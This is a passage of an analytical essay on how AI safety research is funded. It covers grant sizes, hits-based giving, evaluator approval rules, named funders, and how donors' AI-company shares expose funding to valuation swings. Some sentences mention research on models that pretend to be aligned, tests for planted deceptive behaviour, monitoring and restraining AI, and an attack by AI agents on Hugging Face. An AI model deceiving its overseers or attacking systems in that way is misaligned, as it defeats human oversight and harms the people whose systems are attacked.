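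Quarterly targets seem to conflict with the Howard Hughes approach. In theoretical work that the National Academies cite, Manso argued that short contracts and strict rules for ending failed projects suit research that improves a known technology, but that exploring new technologies requires patience and tolerance of failure. ARPA-E combines the two approaches by letting directors explore when they design a programme and choose projects, then managing the chosen teams closely.

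Close management is easiest when the goal is a number. An early ARPA-E programme set targets for electric-car batteries of more than 200 watt-hours per kilogram and no more than $250 per kilowatt-hour. Some alignment projects can have targets like this, such as a test that detects 90% of planted deceptive behaviour. A theory of agents has no obvious numerical target, and a funder who insisted on one might push theorists towards whatever they could measure on current models. The Hughes approach seems better for such work, with a serious review after several years and some money to help people leave if the review goes badly.

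### Many small grants or a few large ones

The case for dividing a budget among many projects assumed that small grants achieve more per dollar. *Big Science vs. Little Science* (Fortin and Currie, 2013) tested this on university researchers in three disciplines who had grants from Canada's Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council. For a four-year period, Fortin and Currie counted each researcher's articles, highly cited articles, total citations, and citations to the most cited article. All four measures rose only weakly with funding, and generally more slowly as grants got larger. Researchers with extra money from Canada's health research agency were no more productive than those without it.

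Suppose impact rises with the square root of funding. A $400,000 grant then achieves twice as much as a $100,000 grant, but four $100,000 grants achieve four times as much as one. Fortin and Currie describe a relationship of this shape, though they did not propose this exact formula. Agencies tend to give their largest grants to the most successful researchers, which should make large grants look more productive than they are. Large grants still had less impact per dollar, which strengthens the finding.

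Most of these researchers already had university jobs, so their grants did not have to pay their salaries. In the opening example of a barbell, ten theorists share $50,000, which gives them $5,000 each. That could pay for a professor's travel or for a student for part of the summer, but it wouldn't let anybody leave another job to work on alignment. A funder who wants many small trials may therefore have to look for people whose living costs somebody else covers.

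There may also be a minimum size for a research group. The review *Size, Accumulation and Performance for Research Grants* mentions a threshold of about five to eight people. Above it, studies have found no conclusive evidence that bigger groups do better, and one study of Norwegian microbiologists found no link between size and productivity. On that evidence, two groups of five theorists might achieve more than ten theorists working alone, and one group of 50 would have no clear advantage over ten groups of five.

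The case for large grants is strongest when research needs expensive equipment. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (2025) gives the examples of telescopes, particle accelerators and supercomputers, which many scientists can share. This argument applies better to alignment experiments that need a lot of computing power than to theory. The paper also notes that a few scientists produce a very large share of all publications and patents, and that past performance is a good guide to future performance. Past performance is less useful when a funder wants ideas for an unfamiliar kind of AI, because few people have a record in the subject.

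### Separating the grant from the scientist

The Hughes investigators, the ERC's winners and ARPA-E's teams all came through a selection process, so their later results reflect both the funding and the people. A fair lottery would separate the two, because its winners and losers are alike on average, and a consistent difference in their later work would be due to the grant. Several funders, including New Zealand's Health Research Council and Germany's Volkswagen Foundation, have used lotteries to choose between proposals that passed a first review.

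But lotteries are a slow way to learn about rare successes. Suppose one kind of funding raises the chance that an article becomes a big hit from 1% to 1.4%, the difference Wang and colleagues' results imply for highly novel work. A trial would need about 11,600 articles in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard. Much smaller trials can detect differences in common outcomes, such as whether a team publishes anything. Researchers can therefore learn much sooner whether risky funding reduces ordinary output than whether it produces more breakthroughs. Large alignment programmes together make only a few hundred grants a year, so there may never be a clear statistical answer about breakthroughs in that field.

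### Applying the results to surprise scenarios

Scientists can cite a paper or patent an invention however AI develops. But research dedicated to an unexpected scenario is useful mainly if that scenario happens, so its value depends on a probability that none of these studies measured.

Better funding methods also leave the choice between scenarios largely unchanged, because they raise a project's chance of success but not the probability of its scenario. Suppose a risky main-line project addresses a scenario with a 90% probability, a theory project addresses one with a 10% probability, and each project has a 10% chance of success. The theory project's success must then do nine times as much good for the two projects to be equally valuable. If patient, Hughes-style support doubled both chances of success to 20%, both projects would be worth twice as much, and the required ratio would still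 be nine. The balance would shift toward theory only if the support helped theorists more than experimenters. Manso's argument gives some reason to expect that, but the studies of funders did not compare the two groups.

Citations could also mislead a funder about which dedicated projects are working. A paper on brain-like AI might attract many citations from neuroscientists without making such an AI safer. Another might contain a method that developers of brain-like AI will need, but have almost no readers until they start building it.

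## How AI safety grantmakers treat unlikely scenarios

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety research, relies more on the judgement of specialist staff than on measures such as citations. It accepts that most grants fail, since a few large successes may outweigh the failures, and calls this approach hits-based giving. Karnofsky (2016), who was helping to lead the foundation when it was called Open Philanthropy, wrote in *Hits-based giving* that it would support work with more than a 90% chance of failing.

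In Karnofsky's simplest example, a $1 million grant that will certainly prevent 500 early deaths is as good as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. A funder who compares grants this way neither avoids nor seeks risk. Hits-based giving therefore differs from a barbell strategy, because it gives no reason to avoid medium-risk projects.

Karnofsky argued that staff shouldn't insist on strong evidence or expert agreement, since an idea that has both will probably find money elsewhere. He also thought few people should make each decision, because a compromise among many tends to be easy to defend but unlikely to be extraordinary. He worried that staff would avoid good grants that were hard to explain in public, so the foundation had one group choose grants and another write them up afterwards.

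The current version of Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* is more cautious. It says that staff's estimates are probably too optimistic more often than too pessimistic, which is a practical reason to prefer safer grants. Staff also try to fund only people with clear goals and "legible outputs", and turn down a project if they aren't sure what success would look like. A project with a small chance of success can pass this test, but passing may be harder for research on a kind of AI that nobody has built, because working out what success would look like is often part of the research.

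### What Coefficient Giving asks for

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million over five months for technical AI safety research, in grants typically between $50,000 and $5 million. Staff listed 21 research areas and marked some as favourites and others as having a high bar for funding.

| Mark | Areas | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite | 8 | Tests of systems that monitor and restrain AI; experiments on models that pretend to be aligned |
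| None | 10 | Theory of why models generalise well or badly; better ways to find concepts inside a network |
| High bar | 3 | New "moonshots" for aligning superintelligence; conceptual work on future risks; more transparent language models |

Research on surprise scenarios fits most naturally under the moonshots and the conceptual work, but staff encouraged applicants who had a choice to avoid both. Staff began the document by predicting that steady progress, without "spectacular breakthroughs", would make AI ever more capable, but added that nobody knew how long the trend would last.

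The request left more room for theory than these marks suggest. One of its two aims was to find safety methods that would still work on AI far beyond human level, and staff thought this would require a more principled theory of how AI behaves. One of the favourites was estimating the chance of very rare misbehaviour from the structure of a network's internal activity. Such work could be valuable in an abrupt takeoff but would be less dependable after a paradigm change, because most of it concerns neural networks like today's.

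Staff could set a high bar for an area without thinking it unimportant. They thought it seriously possible that no current approach would be enough for superintelligence. They also said their list was biased towards subjects their evaluators knew, and did not claim to have found the most important ones. Still, an applicant with an unfamiliar idea faced a higher bar and evaluators less equipped to judge it. An earlier set of grants was even narrower. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) lists $14.5 million for such projects.

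In 2026 Coefficient Giving made its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, to Resolution, an organisation that specialises in theory. Resolution was about a month old when it announced the grant, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). It is led by Geoffrey Irving, who previously researched debate and worked at UK AISI. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes pairing mathematicians with AI systems that can now make real progress in theory. Resolution would also consider strong evidence of why alignment is hard a useful result.

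The grant is a bet that theory can justify confidence in very capable AI, and that AI can do much of the theoretical work in time. The second bet depends on the expected scenario, in which language models keep improving. If they stall before they become good theorists, Resolution will have to rely on people. If they succeed and a different kind of AI follows, a sufficiently general theory might transfer to it. The $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs gives Coefficient Giving some option value, but less than the pilot in the earlier example, because Resolution can meet those conditions by growing, even if the research isn't working.

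This is almost the opposite of dividing a budget among as many trials as possible. The same $160 million would pay for 3,200 grants of $50,000. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, comes closest to funding as many trials as possible. By November 2026 it had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million, according to Manifund, or about $7,200 each, to new people and projects in AI safety and biosecurity. The size of a grant is a poor guide to which scenario it serves, because a tiny grant can pay for entirely conventional work on language models, while the largest grant in the field pays for theory.

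Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026) calls for founders to take on problems that "no one owns". Manifund describes three stages of funding: $200,000 to $2 million to start, $2 million to $20 million for a young organisation, and up to $200 million or more to expand. Stages like these let a funder stop early, but even the smallest is more than the $165,000 that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for the theory network's technical research. Coefficient Giving also publishes a list of the organisations it wants, which helps fill gaps that staff have noticed but is less useful for surprises they haven't thought of.

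Coefficient Giving hedges against uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive. Its post *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes one team that plans for arrival within the next few years, while the other AI teams spread their work across earlier and later dates. The post mentions no similar team that plans for a change in how AI is built.

### How many people have to agree

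An unusual project's chance of getting funded depends partly on how many evaluators have to support it. Suppose a funder has 12 evaluators who judge independently. Each has a 20% chance of supporting a good but unusual project and a 5% chance of supporting a harmful one.

| Supporters needed | Chance the good project gets money | Chance the harmful project gets money |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 12 | 93% | 46% |
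| 2 of 12 | 73% | 12% |
| 7 of 12 | 0.4% | almost none |

A majority vote is very safe, but it would reject nearly every project aimed at an unlikely scenario. If any one evaluator can approve a grant, most of the good projects get funded, but so do many harmful ones. Requiring a second supporter removes most of the harm and keeps most of the benefit. In practice, evaluators talk to each other and share assumptions, so the differences between these rules are smaller.

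Coefficient Giving's approval process is close to the one in the second row. A typical grant now needs active approval from one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. In 2016, every grant needed approval from both Karnofsky and Cari Tuna.

Manifund gives "regrantors" their own budgets, and each can fund a project without asking the others. Manifund (2026) reports that 13 regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025. It would like to run a larger programme, starting 15 proven regrantors with $200,000 each and 20 others with $50,000 each. Small budgets limit how much a mistaken regrantor can spend, but a cheap project can still do serious harm. Manifund's staff argue that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional's last $100,000, because everyone knows of a few opportunities that others have missed. This implies that a grantmaker's attention has diminishing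 returns, as money does.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund designed its process to favour projects that at least one evaluator is excited to fund. In 2025 it had six evaluators on its Main Track and three each on its Freedom and Fairness tracks. It also created an artificial evaluator by averaging everyone's estimates. Each applicant's total was the sum of the recommendations from the three tracks and the artificial evaluator, so a low figure from one track didn't cancel a high figure from another.

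| Recipient | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Average evaluator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,607,000 |
| PIBBSS | $12,000 | $1,002,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,014,000 |
| Eisenstat Research Program | $251,000 | $195,000 | $0 | $147,000 | $593,000 |
| FAR AI | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 | $919,000 |

Almost all of the funding recommended for PIBBSS, the group that supports basic research, came from one track. Other evaluators may have given zeros without thinking its work worthless, because the value of extra money falls as a group receives more. A few enthusiasts could win PIBBSS a large recommendation, but $994,000 of the total was a matching pledge, so the group still had to persuade other donors to give.

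The fund's 2026 round was almost twice as large, and the Freedom Track recommended $31 million, although the organisers had expected $2 million to $4 million. The round also exposed problems with letting small minorities decide. Manifund reports that the head of the company running the process admitted it had caused confusion and a backlash from some evaluators, and that some applications they recommended did not go ahead. The company asked nine outside organisations for non-binding opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants. This consultation was meant for cases where people disagreed about whether a grant would do more good than harm, which resembles asking for a second supporter only when a mistake could do serious harm. The fund also withdrew one recommended grant to an agent theorist because of the theorist's public statements.

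Lightcone Commons, a platform whose developers helped build the Survival and Flourishing Fund's software, lets each donor choose which evaluators to follow and see where their money would go before committing any. Two donors who want to support the same project share its cost in proportion to how much each is giving in that round. For example, donors giving $10 million and $5 million would pay $200,000 and $100,000 towards a $300,000 project. If only the smaller donor wanted to support it, that donor would pay the full amount. Other donors therefore can't outvote someone with unusual views, but that person has to fund the project alone. Manifund expected the first round, with money from several donors, to distribute about $45 million.

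Under all these systems, a minority view can affect funding only if at least one evaluator holds it. If every evaluator expects language models to lead to superintelligence, they will not find the best work on brain-like AI, whatever voting rule they use. The Survival and Flourishing Fund publicly asked for suggestions of people to evaluate its 2026 applications, which may help.

Government programmes usually depend more on formal review. For the Alignment Project, UK AISI judged more than 800 applications on relevance, feasibility, innovation, how usable the results would be, and the team's ability. Staff rejected almost nine in ten, shortlisted 101, and helped those applicants improve their plans. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then chose 60 of the 101. An enthusiastic reviewer may have influenced the board, but had no separate budget to fund a project the board rejected.

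This process still produced a varied list, including economists who study rules and incentives and a nonprofit, LawZero, that is designing an AI to explain the world without pursuing goals of its own. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* explains the company's $7.5 million contribution partly by saying that fundamental breakthroughs might change the alignment problem. The company wanted to support "uncorrelated" research that would matter if today's dominant methods failed to scale as expected. However, OpenAI had no say in the selection, so projects didn't have to meet this aim to be funded.

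### Looking for variety on purpose

MATS, the research training programme, chooses its mentors as a group, to form what MATS (2024) calls a "diverse portfolio of research bets" that might still help if some lines of research fail. Its managers ask how much a mentor's research would reduce the risk from AI, what trusted experts think of it, and whether it could bring about a paradigm shift in alignment research if the field needed one. They also consider whether the mentor could easily find students elsewhere.

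They then assign places to mentors according to the value of one more student. An experienced mentor might receive four places before a new mentor gets one, but the new mentor's first student may be worth more than the experienced mentor's eighth. This is much closer to allocating money by marginal value than to a barbell strategy.

MATS's managers wanted a balanced mix of research, but in the winter of 2023–24, 52% of the students' presentations were about interpretability, and the managers planned to reduce its dominance. MATS had about 60 students in a field of roughly 500 technical researchers, so the managers knew their choices could steer the field. Their budget also depended partly on how much funders liked the mentors, which limits how far MATS can depart from its funders' preferences. MATS still supports theoretical work, and its *Summer 2026* includes agent foundations alongside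 interpretability.

AE Studio, a software consultancy that funds research from its profits, looks for neglected approaches. Its staff argue that the best-known lines of alignment research may be local maxima, meaning that small changes no longer improve them even though better approaches exist, so they want to try many different ideas. Their first ten ideas included copying the brain mechanisms behind empathy, using brain implants to make alignment researchers more capable, and building provably safe AI. They also offered other people prizes for neglected ideas.

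AE Studio's staff don't expect general AI to imitate the brain, but their research on human social instincts might help if it does, as Byrnes expects. They chose neglected ideas that suited a company with experience in brain implants, and such ideas aren't necessarily good. They partly acknowledge this weakness by calling their list a set of first guesses.

### Easy to justify, slow to change

Critics complain that funders prefer projects they can easily defend, and that applicants respond by making their work look conventional. The staff of Lightcone Commons write that many philanthropists care more about publicity than results and police the reputations of the people they support. They say an average charity application takes more than six months, and applicants often have to rewrite it for each of dozens of funders. Lightcone Commons offers an alternative, so it has an interest in making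 this criticism. But a donation adviser similarly writes in *Most donors get risk wrong* that people who take enormous risks with their wealth often give it away very cautiously.

Delay is harder to measure. Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical AI safety, security and training rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In Coefficient Giving's September post, the head of this work said that rapid progress and the spread of AI agents had shortened their own timelines, and that the people who had expected AI soon looked "increasingly correct". Responding to evidence is sensible, but this evidence accumulated over several years, and an abrupt takeoff might give a funder only weeks. A funder who waits for similar evidence of a paradigm change might not begin serious work until the new method is already powerful.

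The foundation can now make large grants quickly once it is convinced. It approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation, and Resolution's grant took six weeks. Both grants went to people with outstanding reputations, so they are weak evidence of how an unknown theorist would fare.

Funders say they have too few staff to investigate every promising idea. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that a new colleague would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. Giving out $30 million in $50,000 grants would mean 600 grants. If each took 20 hours to investigate, one person would need about six years, but only three weeks for six grants of $5 million. A staff shortage therefore pushes funders towards large organisations, even if they have nothing against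 small, strange projects.

Scott Alexander, who has sometimes evaluated applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, was not persuaded. He could name five good organisations that could each use another $10 million. The fund's temporary evaluators also spend only a month or two on their decisions. If deciding that quickly works, Alexander argued, Coefficient Giving should be able to do it too, and if it doesn't, the fund may be doing harm.

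The grantmaker answered that an organisation can perform well and still not be the best use of the next dollar. Some organisations want to depend less on Coefficient Giving, and others are waiting for staff to review them. The foundation also spends much of its effort finding gaps and recruiting founders to fill them, which takes far longer than answering applications. It had closed one of its requests for proposals to make time for this. That is a reasonable response to urgent gaps in work on likely scenarios, but it makes the foundation rely more on its own staff to notice what is missing, and gives people with ideas the staff haven't considered one less way to propose them.

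The harm a bad grant can do is another reason for caution. A commenter on *High-risk high-reward philanthropy* points out that shareholders in a failed company lose only their investment, however much the company harmed others. A philanthropist has to count that harm. But this is a weak reason to turn down theoretical research, which seldom does much harm.

It is also hard to tell whether an idea attracts little interest because people have overlooked it or because it is weak. Suppose 100 ideas attract little interest and five of them deserve money. An evaluator who recognises four of the five, but also accepts a fifth of the weak ones, will approve 4 good ideas and 19 bad ones, so about 17% of the grants will go to good ideas. Hits-based giving can still work at that rate if successes are large enough and failures do little damage. Even so, an honest evaluator might respond by setting a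 high bar for moonshots. A higher bar helps only if it removes a larger share of the weak ideas than of the good ones, and requiring a familiar kind of evidence may remove a larger share of the good ones.

### What happened to earlier grants

One of the few detailed reviews covers a competition that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, held in 2015. Open Philanthropy contributed $1.2 million to it. In Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), staff estimated that about eight of the 37 winning projects would have gone unfunded without this money. After reading the eight projects' first-year reports, they judged that six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected.

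About one in nine of the winning proposals may have depended on a single reviewer's judgement. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, spoke up for 11 proposals in the first round. Ten advanced, probably because of his support, and four of those won grants.

Based on the competition, staff warned that some researchers might relabel their existing work as AI safety without changing it. They said they had low confidence in many of their judgements, and they mostly avoided naming projects to protect people's reputations. A year of progress is too little to judge whether a long shot succeeded, and the review came before language models transformed the field. An independent review of old grants could start with these 37 projects.

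In 2023, four Manifund regrantors gave $143,000 to help start Timaeus, a group that studies how neural networks develop during training and that later merged with Resolution. Manifund's staff calculate that if the grant had been an investment in a company, the stake would have grown 53-fold, to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million that regrantors had given away in total. They argue that when big successes are rare, one can justify the whole programme.

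The argument is sound if the successful grant was worth as much as Manifund estimates. But that estimate comes mainly from Coefficient Giving's later grant to Resolution, so it measures how much another funder liked the merged organisation, not how much safer AI became. Manifund's other listed successes include a widely used test of dangerous knowledge and free tools for interpretability. These are good signs that regrantors can spot talent early, though most of that work addresses the scenarios researchers already expect. Manifund also publishes all its regrants, so outsiders can examine the failures.

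Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that its early AI bets "have aged really well". The article gives the example of Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving helped to start. OpenAI later asked Redwood to help analyse an attack by AI agents on the software platform Hugging Face. But none of the specific hits and misses that Coefficient Giving lists are in AI safety. The hits are in protein design, housing policy and farm animal welfare, and the misses include malaria research and lobbying for pandemic preparedness. One commenter on Coefficient Giving's post thought that an early grant to OpenAI looked "fairly terrible" in hindsight, and wanted a public account of what went wrong.

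AI safety funders publish too little for outsiders to judge whether their long shots have succeeded. In November 2026, according to Manifund, Coefficient Giving's public database didn't include its grant to Resolution. The OpenAI Foundation hadn't published a list of the AI grants it had been finalising in June. The Long-Term Future Fund, once a major source of small grants, closed in 2026, and its last written grant report covered the period up to March 2024. Even complete grant lists wouldn't be enough, because such lists rarely record how likely a funder thought each project was to succeed or which scenario it was for.

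*How many hits does hits-based giving get?* suggests that a proper comparison with safer giving might take decades, and that nobody may ever know the value of preventing a catastrophe. Funders could find out much sooner whether their own forecasts are accurate. Coefficient Giving's staff already forecast each grant's chance of success and track the results. If they had given 100 projects a 10% chance each and only two had met their goals, that would be strong evidence of overconfidence, because accurate forecasts would lead to so few successes only about once in 500 times. Coefficient Giving could publish these totals without naming the failed projects.

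## Funders whose wealth rises and falls with AI

A funder may have to drop even excellent projects if its donors' shares fall in value. A funding portfolio therefore includes donors' unspent money as well as their grants. In AI safety, much of that money is in shares of AI companies, so one surprise can change both which research is useful and how much of it donors can fund.

### Pledges and money

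The largest new source is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that the company went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and that its seven founders say they will give away 80% of their shares. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) describes a new Public Benefit Fund, which will receive 5% of the company's shares if stockholders approve. The board can add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50%.

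*Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* (Faisal, 2026) reports an estimate by the news site TechCrunch that combines this fund with employees' pledges and the company's matching gifts. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) gives a value for the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI.

| Source | Approximate value | Main obstacle to spending it |
|---|---|---|
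| Anthropic founders' pledges | $112 billion | The founders can change their minds |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $80 billion | The company owns the fund and has yet to choose what to support |
| Anthropic employees' pledges | $23 billion | Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's matching gifts | $53 billion | Employees have to give first |
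| OpenAI Foundation's stake | $130 billion | The wealth is in OpenAI shares |

These values aren't strictly comparable. The fund's value is based on a share price of about $95, while the value of the founders' pledges is based on the offer price of $83. The OpenAI figure implies a company valuation of $500 billion, which is probably out of date.

Very little of this was available to spend when Anthropic went public. The offering raised $93.5 billion, but $91.6 billion went to the company, so existing shareholders received only about $2 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Dina (2026) reports in *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'* that employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day. Canelakes (2026) stresses in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that nothing binds the founders to their pledges.

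The pledges also change in value from hour to hour. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*) and closed the next day at $88.91 (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). That drop reduced the value of the founders' pledges from about $150 billion to about $120 billion.

Most of the money may go to other causes. Anthropic says its fund might, for example, help workers who lose out to AI, and the company plans to keep most of its safety research in-house. If the founders honour 70% of the $112 billion they pledged, give away 5% of that amount each year and devote 10% of their giving to AI safety, the field would receive about $390 million a year.

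Others expect more. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates that AI wealth could add at least $37 billion a year to what donors intend to give. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving projected about $40 billion if Anthropic and OpenAI both went public. In *Grantmaking for AI safety*, 80,000 Hours guesses that philanthropists had given AI safety less than $5 billion in total by mid-2026, and that it could receive that much every year if Ransohoff is right.

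How much the field's existing donors can give also depends on AI. Dustin Moskovitz, who with Cari Tuna provides most of Coefficient Giving's money, co-founded Facebook and invested early in Anthropic. The couple moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. Unless the nonprofit has sold the shares, the amount it can give still depends on the share price.

### When it pays to own part of the problem

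Selling AI shares would make a donor's wealth safer, but there is a serious argument for keeping them. *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (Roth Tran, 2017) showed that a charity can sometimes do more good by investing in companies it opposes. A foundation that fights lung cancer might buy extra tobacco shares, because it would then have more money if smoking increased. Roth Tran called this mission hedging.

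In the model, a foundation invests its money, and then an event changes both the size of the problem and the value of the investments. The foundation then spends the money it has. Mission hedging helps if a dollar does more good when the problem is worse. For example, an advertising campaign that persuades 1% of smokers to quit helps more people when more people smoke. Mission hedging also helps if each additional amount of damage does more harm than the last, as when a species loses the last of its habitat.

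A simple formula gives the size of the benefit:

average good = average wealth × average good per dollar + covariance of wealth and good per dollar

Suppose AI is equally likely to advance fast or slowly. A donation of $1 million buys 3 units of safety if AI advances fast, because the danger is greater, and 1 unit if it advances slowly.

| Investment | Wealth if AI is fast | Wealth if AI is slow | Average good |
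|---|---|---|---|
| Diversified assets | $100 million | $100 million | 200 units |
| AI shares | $160 million | $40 million | 260 units |

Both investments are worth $100 million on average, but AI shares do 30% more good because the donor is richer when money matters more. The donor could accept a lower return, since the shares would do as much good as the diversified assets if they were worth only $130 million in the fast world and $10 million in the slow one.

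If a million dollars instead did 1 unit of good in the fast world and 3 in the slow one, the AI shares in the table would do only 140 units of good. A donor therefore has to know where money will be most useful, which may not be where the danger is greatest. *When to diversify* likewise defines the strategy in terms of a donor's future cost-effectiveness.

A donor's best investments also depend on what other donors own. Suppose everyone in the field holds AI shares, so total spending is four times as high in the fast world as in the slow one. If the work is three times as important in the fast world and returns are logarithmic, the next dollar does only three quarters as much good there. A small donor should then prefer assets that hold their value when AI companies do badly. The first AI safety donor had a good reason to own AI shares, but that reason gets weaker as more of the field's wealth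 is invested in them.

*Generalized 'mission hedging'* (Hillebrandt, 2018) lists further conditions for the strategy. Markets must be efficient. The companies must cause the problem, not merely do well when it gets worse, and they must not hedge too much against their own risks. A technology company with many other businesses would therefore be a weaker hedge than one that sells only AI.

Roth Tran's basic model assumes that the investment doesn't make the problem worse. That is plausible when someone buys existing shares from another investor, but most buyers in Anthropic's offering gave their money to Anthropic. Roth Tran also told the American Economic Association that mission hedging suits only foundations fighting a particular activity, so donors with broad goals have less reason to use it.

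### Takeoffs and new paradigms

An abrupt takeoff could make AI shareholders enormously rich, but too late for new grants to help. Suppose that half of all fast worlds in the two-world example end this way. Each $1 million then buys 1.5 units on average in the fast world, and AI shares do 12% more good than diversified assets instead of 30% more. If more than two thirds of fast worlds end this way, diversified assets do more good.

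A donor could still fund preparation with AI shares if their price rose well before the takeoff and the donor sold some in time. Waiting for the price to peak would leave too little time to prepare.

The effect of a paradigm change on these funders' wealth depends on who builds the new kind of AI. If today's leading companies invent it with the help of their language models, as Kokotajlo's view suggests, their shares might rise. If Byrnes is right that brain-like AI will need very little computing power, a small group could compete with companies that have spent heavily on data centres. Shares in both those companies and chipmakers could then fall.

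A donor can't buy shares in a company that doesn't exist yet. If a donor's AI shares fell to $40 million while $1 million still bought 3 units of safety, the shares would fund 120 units, compared with 300 from $100 million in diversified assets. Shares in language-model companies are therefore mainly a hedge for the expected scenario, and can leave donors less prepared for this unexpected one.

### A crash in AI valuations

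AI share prices could also collapse. Austin Chen of Manifund put this possibility first in a list of questions for a meeting on AI safety strategy. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) describes such a collapse as a fall of perhaps 80% in the valuations or revenues of the leading AI companies within two years. One commenter on the list reported a 10% estimate from Claude and said their own guess would have been higher.

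This is a guess, but such a fall wouldn't need to be very large by recent standards. The News International's *AI bubble fears hit OpenAI, Anthropic employees* (2026) gives Anthropic's 2024 value as roughly $40 billion. After an 80% fall from its offer price, the company would still be worth $300 billion, more than seven times its 2024 value, but the founders' pledges would shrink from $112 billion to about $22 billion.

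The field already lost one large donor suddenly in 2022, when FTX collapsed and its charitable fund left researchers without grants it had promised. *When to diversify* treats the episode as a warning against keeping too much charitable wealth in a single risky company. A fall in AI shares might be slower, but it could affect many donors at once. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily exposed, as well as AI company employees and the OpenAI Foundation.

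One reply on Chen's list was that this might not matter, because funding may do much less good in that world. If prices fall because AI has stalled, the danger is less urgent and some current research can wait. But other donors will have less money too, which raises the value of each remaining dollar. If 80% of the field's funding depends on AI shares and those shares lose 80% of their value, total funding falls to 36% of its former level. With logarithmic returns, the next dollar then does more good than before if the work is still more than 36% as important as it was.

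Some alignment research would become more important if AI progress stalled. A theory programme that needs eight years is nearly useless if AI will transform the world in four. If a stall raised the chance of having enough time from 30% to 70%, the programme's expected value would more than double. Researchers might also be cheaper to hire if AI companies were laying people off. A crash could end grants for long projects just when those projects had become a better use of money.

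AI share prices can also fall while AI keeps improving. Cheap rival models might destroy the leading companies' profits, or, in an example from Chen, the government might shut down Anthropic in favour of another company's AI. This would be the worst case for a donor who holds AI shares, because the money for reducing the danger would be gone while the danger remained. The reply that funding matters less after a crash applies only when AI progress slows too.

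### Selling shares, spending sooner and keeping reserves

Donors can protect themselves by selling some of their AI shares. Suppose a donor has $100 million in AI shares that will either double in value or fall by 80%. If the donor keeps them all, they end up with $200 million or $20 million. If the donor first moves $25 million into cash, they end up with $175 million, which is an eighth less, or $40 million, which is twice as much.

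The largest holders can't sell quickly without driving down the price. The founders' pledged shares are worth almost as much as the $119.5 billion that the public offering and a private sale to other companies raised together. The choice of new assets matters too. Faisal reports that a wider fall in AI shares had pushed the Nasdaq, an American stock exchange, into a loss for the year. A commenter on Chen's list had talked to Anthropic employees who seemed to think an AI slowdown would bring down the whole economy. If they are right, cash and safe government bonds would give much better protection than ordinary shares.

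Spending sooner also reduces the risk. If a crash has a 10% chance every two years, there is a 19% chance of one before the fifth annual payment to a project. A funder could avoid this by paying for all five years at the start, but could then no longer stop if the work went badly. Paying in advance therefore suits long theoretical projects better than tests of current models, because funders can rarely judge theoretical work from annual reviews.

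A shortage of grantmakers limits how much faster funders can spend. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) estimates that there are 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers in the world. If each could direct $30 million a year, 60 of them could direct $1.8 billion a year, and $5 billion a year would require about 170.

The remaining option is a reserve that funders can spend within days. Astralis Foundation promised applicants to its recent call for proposals, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a first reply within four weeks and a final decision within eight. That is fast for philanthropy but could be too slow in an abrupt takeoff. A funder could decide in advance who may release the money, which warning signs to watch for, and which teams could put more money to use immediately.

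Cash may still be less useful than access to AI. *Regranting in 2026* describes a $7,200 grant that Joel Becker made in 2023 to Rob Long, a researcher on AI consciousness who mainly needed a desk and access to models. During a takeoff, labs might refuse that access at any price. A reserve for that scenario should therefore include agreements on access and computing power, made while labs still have a reason to negotiate.

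A reserve for a crash only needs to keep researchers at work while the funder looks for new donors. With $20 million, it could support 40 researchers for two years at $250,000 each per year, but somebody has to set that money aside before the crash. Lightcone Commons lets donors join or leave at any time without committing funds, which makes giving easier but doesn't protect researchers if many donors leave at once.

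### Which research the money supports

AI wealth may also affect what donors want to fund. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' valuations. A donor with most of their wealth in Anthropic would lose money if a campaign to halt AI development succeeded. A donor who became rich by betting on language models may find it hard to believe that something else will replace them, and so neglect research on a paradigm change.

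These reasons for suspicion don't show that donors have chosen badly. Tallinn has paid for agent theory despite the exposure Chen suspects, and Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant went to a theory organisation. Donors whose money comes from other industries would still be valuable, because they could keep paying for research after a crash and would have less to lose from what the research concludes.

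## What field-wide counts show about current allocation

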